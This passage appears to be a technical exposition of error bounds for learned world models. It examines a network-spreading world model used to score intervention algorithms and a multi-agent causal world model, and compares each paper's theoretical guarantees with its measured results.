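Papers on new world models sometimes include a bound of this type alongside their experiments. In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems*, Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to predict how a rumour or an epidemic spreads through a network after an intervention. A coding agent writes algorithms that choose the interventions, and the model scores the algorithms in place of a slower simulator.

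Their theorem assumes that the model's one-step TV error is at most ε at every state and action that the candidate algorithms can reach. If the score has range B_R and an episode has H steps, the chosen algorithm is worse than the best candidate by at most

2 · B_R · H · ε,

plus a term for imperfect search. The proof is the coupling argument described earlier. With their horizon of ten steps, ε must be below 0.05 for the bound to be smaller than the whole range of scores.

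The assumption is much stronger than it looks, because a state here is the condition of the whole network. Suppose 1,000 people each catch a rumour in the next step with probability 0.10, independently, and the model puts each probability at 0.11. Each probability is off by only 0.01, but the TV distance between the true and predicted distributions over the whole network is about 0.4. The networks in the experiments have from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 nodes.

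The main text of the paper gives no value for ε. Its accuracy measures are averages over nodes, such as a Brier score (a mean squared error of predicted probabilities) of at most 0.0006, and these averages do not bound the TV error of a whole state. The true process is a simulator with known probabilities, so one could in principle estimate ε.

The measured results are far better than such a bound could guarantee. After ten steps, the predicted number of affected nodes was within 2.2% of the simulator's for four types of spreading process and 6.0% too low for the fifth. The bias stayed stable over the horizon, so the errors did not compound as practitioners fear. On new networks of two familiar types, the model ranked 90.2% and 86.1% of pairs of algorithms the same way as the simulator. Choosing an algorithm by the model's score lost 0.11% and 0.13% of the reward, compared with 10.3% and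 12.0% for a random choice. On an unfamiliar type of network, the loss was 1.18%.

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, derive a bound on how well a model predicts the value of policies that differ from those in its data. They record expert agents whose actions are replaced by random ones with probability σ, so that the data show what happens when agents depart from their habits. For N samples and n agents, the error bound is of order

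1/√(N · σⁿ).

With four agents, halving σ therefore requires 16 times as much data for the same guarantee.

The proof uses the simulation lemma and applies only to tables of transition probabilities, but the trained models are neural networks and two of the three main tasks have continuous states. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell leave extending the bound with covering numbers to future work and treat it as qualitative guidance for their system.

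The experiments test the bound's prediction that error falls as σ increases. Under adversarial policies, the prediction error fell steadily with σ, by up to two orders of magnitude on a navigation task. With two agents, the bound falls by a similar factor, 99, between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.99. This similarity does not confirm the bound, because the bound concerns errors in value, while the experiments measured squared errors in the predicted next state.

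The trend also fails on altered layouts, where very strong randomisation (high σ) made the models worse even though the bound keeps improving as σ grows. The bound treats the smallest probability of visiting a state as fixed. But this probability depends on σ, because agents that act almost at random seldom reach the states that require coordination.
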